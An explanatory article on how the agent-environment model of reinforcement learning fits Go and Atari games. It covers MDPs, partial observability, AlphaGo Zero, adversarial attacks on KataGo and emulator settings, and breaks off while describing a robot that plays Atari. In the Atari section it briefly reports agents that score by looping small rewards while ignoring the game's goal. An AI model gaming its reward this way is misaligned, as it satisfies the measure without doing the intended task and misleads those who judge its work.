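# Where the agent-environment model of reinforcement learning fits real settings and where it does not

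## The agent-environment model and what it assumes

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the results of its own choices. The program tries an action, receives a number, and over many tries shifts towards the actions that bring the largest totals. Nobody tells it the right answer, whereas in supervised learning a program trains on examples that people have already labelled with the right answer.

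Researchers describe every reinforcement learning task with the same two-part model. The agent chooses actions, and the environment is everything outside the agent that responds to them. After each action the agent receives an observation, which may reveal only part of the situation, and a reward, a single number whose total it learns to increase. The model applies to a program that plays Go, a controller that steers a balloon and a language model that answers questions. For each task, someone has to decide what counts as an action, what the agent observes, where the reward comes from, and where the agent ends and the environment begins, which is easy for Go but hard for a car in traffic.

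The model comes from the mathematics of control. In the 1950s Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, a method for making decisions in stages that computes the value of a situation from the values of the situations that follow it. In 1957 he introduced the Markov decision process, a version in which outcomes depend partly on chance. *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965) addressed the case in which the controller sees only part of the situation. Research on trial-and-error learning, which began in animal psychology, developed mostly separately from this work until the late 1980s. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto presented the combined vocabulary in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, first published in 1998.

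### One turn of the loop

In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto (2018) give the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The agent makes only the broad decisions and observes only whether the battery is high or low.

When the battery is low, the agent can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to the charger. These options make up its action set at that step. Suppose it searches. With probability $\beta$ the battery lasts, the robot earns one unit of reward for each can it finds, and the next observation is "low" again. With probability $1-\beta$ the battery runs flat, somebody has to rescue and recharge the robot, the reward is $-3$, and the next observation is "high". That completes one turn, and the agent chooses again.

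Turns can vary in length, as long as the agent and environment alternate. A turn can be a millisecond of motor control or a decision about what to study for the next four years.

### The Markov decision process

The loop alone leaves open how the environment responds. The Markov decision process (MDP) fills this in. It has a set of states, where a state is a description of the situation that, together with the next action, fixes the probabilities of what follows. It also has a set of actions for each state and one function that governs everything else:

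$$p(s', r \mid s, a) = \Pr\{S_{t+1}=s',\ R_{t+1}=r \mid S_t=s,\ A_t=a\}$$

The probability that the next state is $s'$ and the reward is $r$, given that the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, is written $p(s', r \mid s, a)$. For the robot, $p(\text{high}, -3 \mid \text{low}, \text{search}) = 1-\beta$.

The formula contains two restrictions. It includes nothing that happened before $s$, which is the Markov property. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state rather than on the world, so a good state has to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. The formula also has no time index, which means the environment is stationary, with the same probabilities at every step.

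A policy is the agent's rule for acting. In an MDP it has the form $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. The agent's aim is a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards from some step onwards, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

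The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If the agent receives a reward of 1 on every step forever, the plain sum is infinite, but the discounted sum is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, also interpret the discounted sum as the expected plain sum if the run had a $1-\gamma$ chance of ending at each step. $\gamma$ can be 1 when a task has a natural end, as a board game does. One run from a starting state to such an end is an episode, after which the environment resets.

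Castro (2025) points out in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that the best policy depends on the discount rate $\gamma$, and that if the same algorithm runs with two discount rates, neither resulting policy is better in any obvious sense. At $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts. That is enough when actions do not affect later situations, and the problem is then a contextual bandit, in which the agent sees a context, chooses once, and receives a reward.

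Bellman's contribution was an equation for the value of a state, meaning the return an agent can expect from there if it acts as well as possible:

$$v_*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s', r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\big[r + \gamma v_*(s')\big]$$

There is one such equation per state, and solving them together gives the best policy directly. An exact solution requires accurate knowledge of $p$, enough computing power and states that have the Markov property. Sutton and Barto say that these conditions rarely hold in practice. Backgammon meets the first and third, since its rules are known and the board shows everything, but it has about $10^{20}$ states, so an exact solution would take thousands of years to compute. Reinforcement learning methods instead approximate the solution from experience.

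### When the agent sees only part of the state

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the world still runs as an MDP, but the agent sees an observation $o$ instead of the state. It receives $o$ with probability $O(s', a, o)$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. Kaelbling and colleagues consider an agent that maps its latest observation straight to an action, with no memory of earlier ones. Such an agent does the same thing in every place that looks the same. Some randomness in its choices helps because it keeps the agent from looping forever, but the agent needs memory to act really well.

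The memory can take an exact form. The agent keeps a belief $b$, a probability for each state the world might be in, and updates it after every step:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s', a, o)\,\sum_{s} T(s, a, s')\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

Here $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. The sum is the probability that the agent is in $s'$ after the action, before accounting for the new observation. Multiplying by $O$ gives more weight to states that make the observation more likely, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

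Kaelbling and colleagues give an example in which an agent moves along a row of four squares. The third square is the goal, and the other three look alike. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west. If a wall blocks the move, the agent stays where it is. The agent starts out believing that it is equally likely to be on any of the three non-goal squares. It moves east and does not see the goal, so its probabilities for the four squares, from left to right, become 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74, so the agent is fairly sure that it is at the right-hand end.

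A correct belief contains all the information from the past that bears on the present state. A POMDP can therefore be treated as an MDP whose states are beliefs. But updating the belief requires $T$ and $O$, which a learning agent usually does not have. Designers therefore tend to give the agent its last few observations, or a neural network that carries some memory from step to step, and the agent learns during training what to keep.

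### A corridor that takes one bit of memory

Bakker (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory*, tested a network of that kind on a T-shaped maze, and researchers have used variants of the maze ever since. In the variant that *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (2024) describes, the agent starts at one end of a corridor of length $L$, where it sees a cue that indicates whether to turn up or down at the far end. The cue then disappears, and the junction always looks the same. The correct turn earns 1 and the wrong turn earns 0. An episode lasts $L+1$ steps, just enough to walk the corridor and turn.

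Suppose that the two cues are equally likely, and take a policy without memory. Its observation at the junction is the same after either cue, so it turns up with the same probability $q$ after either cue. Its expected return is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,q + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The $q$ cancels, and a policy that sometimes fails to reach the junction does worse, so a policy without memory can earn at most 0.5, however long it is trained. If the agent instead stores one bit, 1 for "up" and 0 for "down", and turns accordingly, its return is 1 every time. Discounting shrinks both figures by the same factor. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $L = 10$, they become about 0.17 and 0.35.

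Other rewards change the size of the gap but do not remove it. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) uses a corridor of length 10, with a reward of +4 for the correct side and −0.1 for the wrong one. An agent that reaches the junction and guesses averages 1.95, while one that remembers gets 4.

The true state of the maze is the pair of cue and position. The observation no longer includes the cue after the first square, so the stored bit supplies it. One bit is enough for a corridor of any length, but learning to keep that bit is harder than having room for it. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies the least memory a policy needs to reproduce an expert's behaviour. In a related test, where the agent must answer a question about a cue it saw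 earlier, the memory required did not grow with the delay, but training became less reliable. With cues of two or three bits and a delay of 100 steps, none of 32 training runs produced a memory that held enough of the cue.

### Where the agent stops

The bit can also be stored outside the agent. Li and colleagues warn that a robot's policy can store information in the robot's own pose. A robot in the corridor could lean to one side when it sees the cue, then check its posture at the junction. Whether this counts as memory depends on whether the body is part of the agent.

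Sutton and Barto's convention is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. A robot's motors, joints and sensors are therefore part of the environment, as are an animal's muscles and skeleton. The computation of the reward is also part of the environment, even when it happens on a chip inside the robot, because the reward defines the task and an agent that could set it at will would have no task. The agent may still know exactly how its reward is computed, since the boundary marks "the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge".

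This rule still leaves a lot of freedom, because the designer chooses what the agent controls. In an exercise about driving, Sutton and Barto suggest that the actions could be movements of the wheel and pedals, torques at the tyres, muscle twitches, or choices of where to drive. They ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one. The agent can also be a small part of a machine. The textbook's opening chapter describes an agent that only monitors a robot's battery and sends commands to the robot's control system. Its environment is the rest of the robot and the robot's surroundings.

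Moving the boundary between agent and environment can change the value function, even when the machine stays the same. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers systems that process their input before the learning part receives it, as when software shrinks a camera image. That step can be counted as part of the environment or the agent, and the choice matters because some guarantees about learning algorithms depend on the value function. Jiang responds with an analysis of one standard algorithm that holds wherever the boundary is drawn.

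*The Agent-Environment Boundary* (Gupta, 2024) suggests that the line between actions and observations can move as an agent gains control over its surroundings, though nobody has a settled theory of this. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) observes that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the MDP and its relatives, but no standard model of an agent, which makes questions about the boundary hard to state in general terms.

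A Markov game extends the MDP to $n$ agents, each with its own action set and its own reward, and the next state depends on all their actions: $p(s', r_1, \dots, r_n \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$. If all the other agents keep to fixed policies, any one agent can treat them as part of its environment and faces an ordinary MDP. Sutton and Barto treat a tic-tac-toe opponent this way in their opening chapter, where a simple learning rule converges to the best play against any fixed opponent. If the opponent also learns, the agent's environment keeps changing, and the convergence guarantee no longer applies.

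### Seven assumptions

Anyone who describes a real task in these terms takes on some or all of the following.

1. The boundary is clear. One can say which part chooses and which part responds, and the line stays where it is during a run.
2. Agent and environment take turns. The environment responds to an action and then, in every respect that matters, waits for the next one.
3. The action set is fixed. Designers can list the actions, or give their range, before training starts. The list may depend on the state (the can-collecting robot has no option to recharge when its battery is high), but the rule behind the list does not change.
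4. The observations suffice, given memory. Whatever matters for the future is in what the agent has seen so far, and a memory of practical size can hold it.
5. The reward is a single number that comes from outside the agent. That one number can express any goal is itself a conjecture, the reward hypothesis.
6. The rules are stationary. The same action in the same state has the same chances of leading to the same results, today and next year.
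7. Episodes repeat. The environment can return to a standard start, and each run is independent of how the last one ended.

The bare loop requires only the boundary, the turns, the action set and the reward, so it can run in a world whose rules change every day. The MDP adds stationary rules and a state that includes everything relevant. The POMDP relaxes the second requirement by letting the agent use memory to make up for what it can't currently observe. Neither model requires episodes, because discounting keeps the return finite in a task that never ends. Episodes matter for training because the usual methods estimate how good a policy is from many runs, which is far easier if the runs start from comparable situations.

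In theory, the MDP's two extra assumptions are hard to violate, because the state can be defined as the agent's entire history. That state omits nothing the agent has seen, and because it includes a count of the steps so far, any change in the rules over time can be treated as depending on the state. Some formalisms use histories throughout and do without a Markov state. But no history ever occurs twice, so an agent can learn from such states only if it can tell which of them to treat alike, and that is the problem a good state description was supposed to solve. We therefore learn little about a real task from knowing that it can be written as an MDP, unless it can be written with states that recur often enough to learn from.

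Researchers differ in how strictly they hold to the formal model. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the environments in use, calls the MDP a convenient abstraction, not a requirement, and notes that many newer environments, especially those with language, memory or software tools, violate the Markov assumption. Castro is stricter. Researchers define their algorithms on MDPs and then test them on software, usually without saying precisely how the two correspond. Castro wants them to write down that correspondence by specifying the states, the available actions, how episodes start, the reward and what determines the next state.

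## Go, the closest fit, and where it still fails

Go meets the seven assumptions almost exactly. Two players take turns placing a stone on one of the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, or passing. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones, and removes it from the board, by occupying every empty point next to it. The game ends after two passes in a row. Each player scores points for the area they hold, White receives a fixed number of extra points, the komi, for moving second, and the player with more points wins.

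AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program from DeepMind, learned Go by starting from random play, without using human games. Its successor AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi.

### Actions and reward

AlphaGo Zero's action set has 362 entries, one for each intersection and one for the pass, and a neural network gives each entry a probability. Earlier programs excluded some legal moves that are nearly always bad, but Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues kept them all in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Chess needs a longer list. Silver, Hubert and colleagues used 4,672 entries to cover the ways a piece can move in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). For every game, they set the probability of illegal moves to zero and rescaled the rest.

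The reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, given only at the end of the game. Capturing stones earns no reward, and a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty. The designers still had to choose how to score games. Human players stop when they agree which stones cannot avoid capture, and their usual scoring rules give no clear result if a game stops before the borders are settled. AlphaGo Zero therefore trained under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which a computer can apply to any final position, and its games lasted at most 722 moves.

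### Why the board is not a Markov state

The board alone lacks the Markov property in Go, because the legal moves can differ between two identical boards. Suppose that Black captures a single white stone, and that White could immediately capture the stone that did it. That would return the board to its position before Black's move, and the players could repeat these captures forever. The rules forbid such repetitions, so White has to play elsewhere first. But the same arrangement of stones can also arise without a capture on the previous move, and then White may take the stone.

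AlphaGo Zero fixes this by including a short, fixed-length history in its input, which consists of 17 grids of ones and zeros. Eight grids mark the player's own stones in the current position and the seven before it, and eight do the same for the opponent's stones. The last grid shows whose turn it is. The network needs this to account for which side receives the komi, which is not visible on the board.

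The repair is slightly incomplete, though the remaining gaps matter little in ordinary play. The ban on repetition covers the whole game, but the input goes back only seven positions. Separate software supplies the legal moves, so the program never breaks the rule, but the network evaluates the current position without information about any position older than those seven. The input for Go also contains no move count, so the network's evaluation cannot reflect how close the game is to the 722-move limit.

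### Search with exact rules

The program has the exact rules, so it can compute the position that follows from any move and try out continuations before it commits itself. It does this with Monte Carlo tree search, which during training runs 1,600 simulations for each move. A simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly picks the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

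Here $Q$ is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, $P$ is the network's probability for it, $N$ counts how often the search has tried it, and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates who will win from there, and the search includes this estimate in $Q$ for every move on the path. In match play, the program then chooses the move that the search tried most often.

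The search runs a copy of the game inside the agent, but the rules are still part of the environment because the agent cannot change them. The agent does not know how the opponent will play, so in the simulations it uses its own network to choose moves for both sides.

### Self-play, step by step

1. The network starts with random weights.
2. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself and chooses every move by search. In the first 30 moves of a game it picks moves at random, in proportion to how often the search visited them. Added noise lets the search try unlikely moves throughout.
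3. For each position $s$, the program stores the search's move proportions $\pi$ and the eventual result $z$, which is +1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move.
4. Training on positions from the latest 500,000 games adjusts the network so that its move probabilities $p$ approach $\pi$ and its estimate $v$ approaches $z$. The quantity to minimise is $(z-v)^2 - \pi^\top \log p$, plus a small penalty on large weights.
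5. The new network plays 400 games against the best one and replaces it if it wins more than 55%. AlphaZero omits this test and updates a single network continually.

The search usually finds better moves than the network alone would. Training the network to imitate the search therefore improves the network, and a better network improves the next search. After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0.

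### The opponent as part of the environment

For the agent, one turn of the loop consists of its own move and the opponent's reply. Write $f(s,a)$ for the position that follows from move $a$, and $\mu$ for the opponent's policy. The probability of the next position the agent faces is then

$$p_\mu(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{b\,:\,f(f(s,a),\,b)=s'} \mu\big(b \mid f(s,a)\big)$$

The rules $f$ never change, but in self-play $\mu$ is the agent's own policy and changes with every update, so the environment is not stationary during training.

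This is tolerable because Go is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and both players see everything. In such a game each position has a value under best play by both sides. Seen from the player to move, and leaving aside positions where the game is over, it satisfies

$$v^*(s) = \max_a \big[-v^*(f(s,a))\big]$$

where $s$ includes whatever history the rules require. The equation resembles Bellman's, except for the minus sign, which is there because the next move belongs to the opponent. It does not contain $\mu$. The environment changes as the agent learns, but the best policy stays the same, and an agent that found it would get at least $v^*$ against any opponent whatever. Several pricing algorithms that each maximise their own profit have no such fixed target.

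*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) cites proofs that idealised versions of self-play converge to an unexploitable policy. One such version is fictitious play, where each player repeatedly plays an exact best reply to the average of the opponent's past play. The average matters because an agent that trains only against its latest self can cycle forever. In rock-paper-scissors, it moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock.

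A real Go program satisfies the conditions of these proofs only loosely. It plays against recent versions of itself, its replies are approximate, and it sees a tiny fraction of the game's roughly $10^{172}$ positions. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues saw no cycling as AlphaGo Zero trained, and other researchers have argued that games like Go resemble rock-paper-scissors less as the players get stronger. This is encouraging evidence about opponents that resemble the agent, but the proofs guarantee safety against every opponent.

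### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues tested how far KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, falls short of that promise. KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. The researchers trained a second agent, the adversary, to beat it. They kept KataGo fixed, so the adversary's task was an ordinary MDP.

The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. In training it could also query KataGo's network on any position, though it had no access to the weights. Its search used the network's outputs to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started from random weights and trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones, and finally against versions that searched more.

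The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. It left a few hopeless stones inside KataGo's territory and induced KataGo to pass. A human would count those stones as dead, but under Tromp-Taylor rules KataGo got no points for the territory around them, so the adversary passed too and won. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and this adversary lost all its next 1,000 games.

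They repeated the training against the patched program and got a different attack. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. Training this cyclic attack took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo, and it won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search.

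More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won most games. At 4,096 visits per move (a visit is roughly one simulation), the unpatched program is already much stronger than the best humans, yet the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. The adversary won 82% of 50 games at a million visits per move and 72% of 50 games at ten million. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

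The adversary is a poor player that loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. This is the rock-paper-scissors pattern at a level of skill where it was supposed to have faded. Exploitability measures the size of the weakness as the amount by which the best possible opponent's expected result would exceed the value of the game. If the players alternate colours, that value is 0 on the scale from −1 to +1. The adversary's win rate of 97.3% gives it an expected result of $0.973 - 0.027 = 0.946$, so KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits would be at least 0.946 out of a possible 1.

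People can use the cyclic attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, learned it from the adversary's game records and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server in more than 90% of games. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Without retraining, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs, and human players have since beaten both with the same idea. A fault in KataGo's code alone therefore can't explain why the attack works.

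### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions with a cyclic attack under way. In MDP terms, they changed where some episodes begin. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but retrained versions of it kept winning.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two further defences. The first alternated between training the attacker and training the defender for nine rounds, and the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. New or retrained attackers beat the later KataGo versions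 and both of the further defences.

| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared positions, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% |
| Prepared positions, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Prepared positions, May 2024 | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | cyclic | 512 | 81% |
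| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the separately trained attacker almost never won once the defender searched more, and that the cyclic attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell to 27% at 65,536 visits. But a defender that learned to beat one cyclic attack did not learn the general point about rings, which a novice can pick up from a short explanation.

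The gift attack exploits the repetition rule. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones to capture one back, but the recapture is illegal because it would repeat an earlier position. KataGo's observation explicitly marks the moves this rule forbids, so better memory would not obviously have helped.

Since the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, though they have not ruled out a weakness of deep learning in general. An agent that plays only copies of itself may settle on a way of judging groups that works in all of those games. If neither side ever steers towards a large ring, a wrong judgement about rings loses no games in training. One remedy they propose is to train against a varied population of opponents, a more thorough form of the mixing with past versions that OpenAI used for Dota 2. The obstacle is computing power. In the nine-round defence, finding attacks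 took 18 times as much of it as learning to resist them.

Later work has looked for ways to find weaknesses with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which does not need to train an adversary to search for situations where a given agent fails. It also describes MAESTRO, which builds a training programme by choosing environments and opponents together.

In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns, according to a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 (*韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). Shin tried to keep the game simple and protect his lead. He lost the first game and won the other two, the last by 11.5 points (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). A month later the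 former champion Ke Jie said that people can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", with messy moves that the program keeps answering until it loses, even with a nine-stone head start (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). His remarks fit what Pelrine had done years earlier.

The best player in the world needs a two-stone handicap to beat KataGo at ordinary Go, while someone who knows the trick can give KataGo nine stones and still win. The rules, action set and reward are the same in both cases. They define the task completely, but they don't specify which opponents the agent trains against, and KataGo's strength depends heavily on that.

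## Atari games, on an emulator and played by a robot

Researchers who use Atari games have had to decide what the agent controls, what it sees and when an episode ends, whereas Go's public, exact rules give every program nearly the same actions, reward and ending. Most of these researchers use the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Marc Bellemare and colleagues introduced in 2013. It connects a learning program to Stella, an emulator of the Atari 2600 console from the 1970s. The usual test set has about 60 games. In 2015 a DeepMind program called DQN (deep Q-network) reached human-level scores on a large share of them, learning only from the screen and the score. DQN uses a neural network to estimate the return that would follow each action, and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate.

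Castro finds something to correct in each component of the obvious description of a game as an MDP, in which the screen is the state, the joystick positions are the actions and the emulator is the function $p$. Castro calls the general problem the formalism-implementation gap. Some of the settings that change the actions, observations, rewards and episodes are in the ALE, and others are in libraries such as Gymnasium and Dopamine, through which most researchers use the ALE.

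### Eighteen joystick events

The joystick has nine positions (the centre and eight directions) and one fire button, which makes 18 possible actions. In many games, some of these actions are duplicates. In Phoenix, for example, up-left, left and down-left all have the same effect. By default the ALE removes duplicates, which leaves 8 actions in Phoenix and 4 in Breakout (left, right, fire and doing nothing). With the shorter list, the agent doesn't have to learn which actions matter, but the action set differs from game to game. Castro trained DQN with both lists and found that the choice had a large effect on its scores.

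People originally played Pong and Breakout with a paddle, a knob whose angle sets the position of the bat. The ALE replaces the knob with discrete moves left and right. A person can move the bat across the screen with one quick turn of the knob, while the agent has to hold "left" until the bat gets there, so the agent's game may be harder or easier than the original.

*CALE* (Farebrother and Castro, 2024) added continuous actions for the joystick, though not yet for the paddle. The agent outputs three numbers: how far to push the stick (from 0 to 1), the angle (from $-\pi$ to $\pi$), and a value for the fire button (from 0 to 1). The agent's actions are therefore continuous, but the console still registers only the 18 discrete events, so a push counts only if it passes a threshold $\tau$. A high threshold makes the stick less responsive. At $\tau = 0.9$ the diagonals disappear, because a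 stick pushed all the way into a corner travels only about 0.71 along each axis.

After 200 million frames of training per game on this version, soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions, was far behind DQN overall, although it did better in Asteroids, Bowling and Centipede. Researchers had tuned DQN for the ALE, but nobody had tuned SAC for the new version, so this result does not show that continuous actions make the games harder. In a shorter test, a variant of SAC that chose from the ordinary 18 actions did even worse than the continuous one.

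### What the network receives

The console draws 60 frames a second. With the usual settings the agent chooses an action on every fourth frame, as OpenAI's Dota 2 agent does, and the ALE repeats that action in between, which gives 15 decisions a second. After each decision the ALE combines the last two of the four frames by keeping the larger value of each pixel. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains that this compensates for the old hardware. Some games draw an object only on every other frame, and on a 1970s television the screen's afterglow hid the gaps.

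The library then shrinks the image to 84 by 84 grey pixels and stacks it on the three images before it. If the agent chose its last action at frame $t$, and $x_k$ is the $k$-th frame, the network's next input is

$$\big[\max(x_{t-9},x_{t-8}),\ \max(x_{t-5},x_{t-4}),\ \max(x_{t-1},x_{t}),\ \max(x_{t+3},x_{t+4})\big]$$

The stack contains 28,224 numbers and covers a little under a quarter of a second. It serves the same purpose as the eight board positions in AlphaGo Zero's input. A single frame of Pong shows the ball's position but not its direction, which takes at least two frames to determine.

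Castro varied frame stacking and frame skipping for DQN on five games and found that each could change the results a lot. Castro takes this as a sign that the ALE is not an MDP, at least when the screen is treated as the state. The effect of stacking supports that conclusion, since older frames would add nothing if a single frame were a complete state. The effect of skipping is weaker evidence, because an agent that acts more often faces a different control problem even if it observes the full state.

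The underlying game is an MDP because, as Machado and colleagues note, the console's memory and the joystick input determine what the emulator does next. The Atari 2600 has only 128 bytes of memory, so the true state is far smaller than the image. But the agent normally sees only recent images, so its input lacks anything that left the screen more than a quarter of a second ago or never appeared on it. The agent therefore faces a POMDP, with stacked images serving as a very short memory. The DQN paper partly dealt with this by defining the state as the whole sequence of screens and actions so far, but its program used only four images. Castro adds that the distinction may matter most for methods that learn a model of the environment, since their theory often refers to true states.

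### Starts, rewards and lost lives

Each game on the emulator begins the same way. To vary the start, the DQN researchers had the program do nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30, and most libraries still do this. How much this changes depends on the game, and in Freeway it makes no difference.

Rewards come from the game's score, and the scale of scores varies widely between games. Pong awards 1 point at a time, while other games award hundreds. DQN therefore clips every reward to the range from −1 to 1, which lets one learning rate work for all games. But clipping also makes a reward of 1 and a reward of 1,000 identical to the agent, so it learns to prefer two events worth 1 point each to a single event worth 1,000. Castro describes clipping as making the reward itself partially observable.

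Researchers then grade the agent on the undiscounted raw score of the whole game instead. Castro asks them to report the training and evaluation discount rates separately. Even the raw score can differ from what a human player would call winning. Machado and colleagues mention games in which an agent can maximise its score by collecting small rewards in a loop and ignoring the main goal.

In many games the player has several lives. DQN's training episodes ended when the agent lost a life, but its test episodes were whole games. Under this training rule, the agent learns to expect no reward after losing a life, even though the real game continues if any lives remain. Later work found that the rule can also hurt performance, and Machado and colleagues recommend ending episodes only when the game is over. By default, Gymnasium and Dopamine continue the episode after a lost life, while CleanRL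 and Stable-Baselines3 end it. Castro found that this setting, too, had a large effect on DQN's scores, so someone who runs the same algorithm in two libraries with their default settings may be solving two different problems.

The same looseness affects comparisons between algorithms. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow, a later program that combines several improvements to DQN, and found that their ranking could change with the choice of games. A method called SimPLe reportedly beat Rainbow when both had little training data, but other researchers then tuned Rainbow for that setting and it did much better than SimPLe.

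### Playing from memory

The Atari 2600 has no source of randomness and the emulator is deterministic, so the same sequence of actions always produces the same game. An agent can therefore memorise a good sequence and ignore the screen.

Machado and colleagues built a program, the Brute, that keeps a tree of every sequence of actions and screens it has encountered. One try shows what a sequence leads to, so the Brute replays the best sequence it has found and occasionally changes a move at random to look for a better one. In an earlier evaluation, it outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

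Random waiting at the start does not stop such a program, because everything after the start is still deterministic. Machado and colleagues instead introduced sticky actions. On every frame there is a probability $\varsigma$ that the emulator ignores the agent's new action $a_t$ and repeats the action it executed last:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

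They chose $\varsigma = 0.25$. A new action then takes effect a third of a frame late on average, and the chance that it never takes effect during the four frames of a decision is $0.25^4$, or about 0.4%. They ran each program for 50 million frames with and without sticky actions. The table gives average scores over the last 100 episodes.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
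|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute collapses and DQN hardly changes. DQN had the same opportunity to memorise, but its scores evidently did not depend on it.

Sticky actions slightly complicate the formal model. The next frame now also depends on the last action the emulator executed, so that action becomes part of the state. Machado and colleagues wanted to keep this extra dependence as small as possible, which is one reason they did not use random delays. The other reason is that random delays give the agent less control. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid and loses a life by jumping off the edge. With sticky actions, an agent heading for the edge can release the joystick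 early and will very probably stop in time. With a random delay, the old action continues until the delay has passed, whatever the agent does in the meantime.

### A robot at the joystick

In *Physical Atari* (2026), Javed, Modayil and colleagues built a robot to play the same games outside the emulator's closed loop. It moves an ordinary Atari joystick with three servo motors. They also built a small box that runs the ALE and shows the game on a 5-inch screen. A camera films the screen, and a desktop computer turns the images into motor commands. The robot and the box can be built for under $1,000.

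No cable delivers the reward to the agent, so the box displays it beside the game using two AprilTags, square black-and-white markers that a camera can identify. One marker shows whether the latest reward was 0, 1 or −1. The other changes each time a new non-zero reward arrives, so the computer can tell two rewards of 1 in quick succession from a single one. Four more markers at the corners let the computer find the game screen in the camera image.

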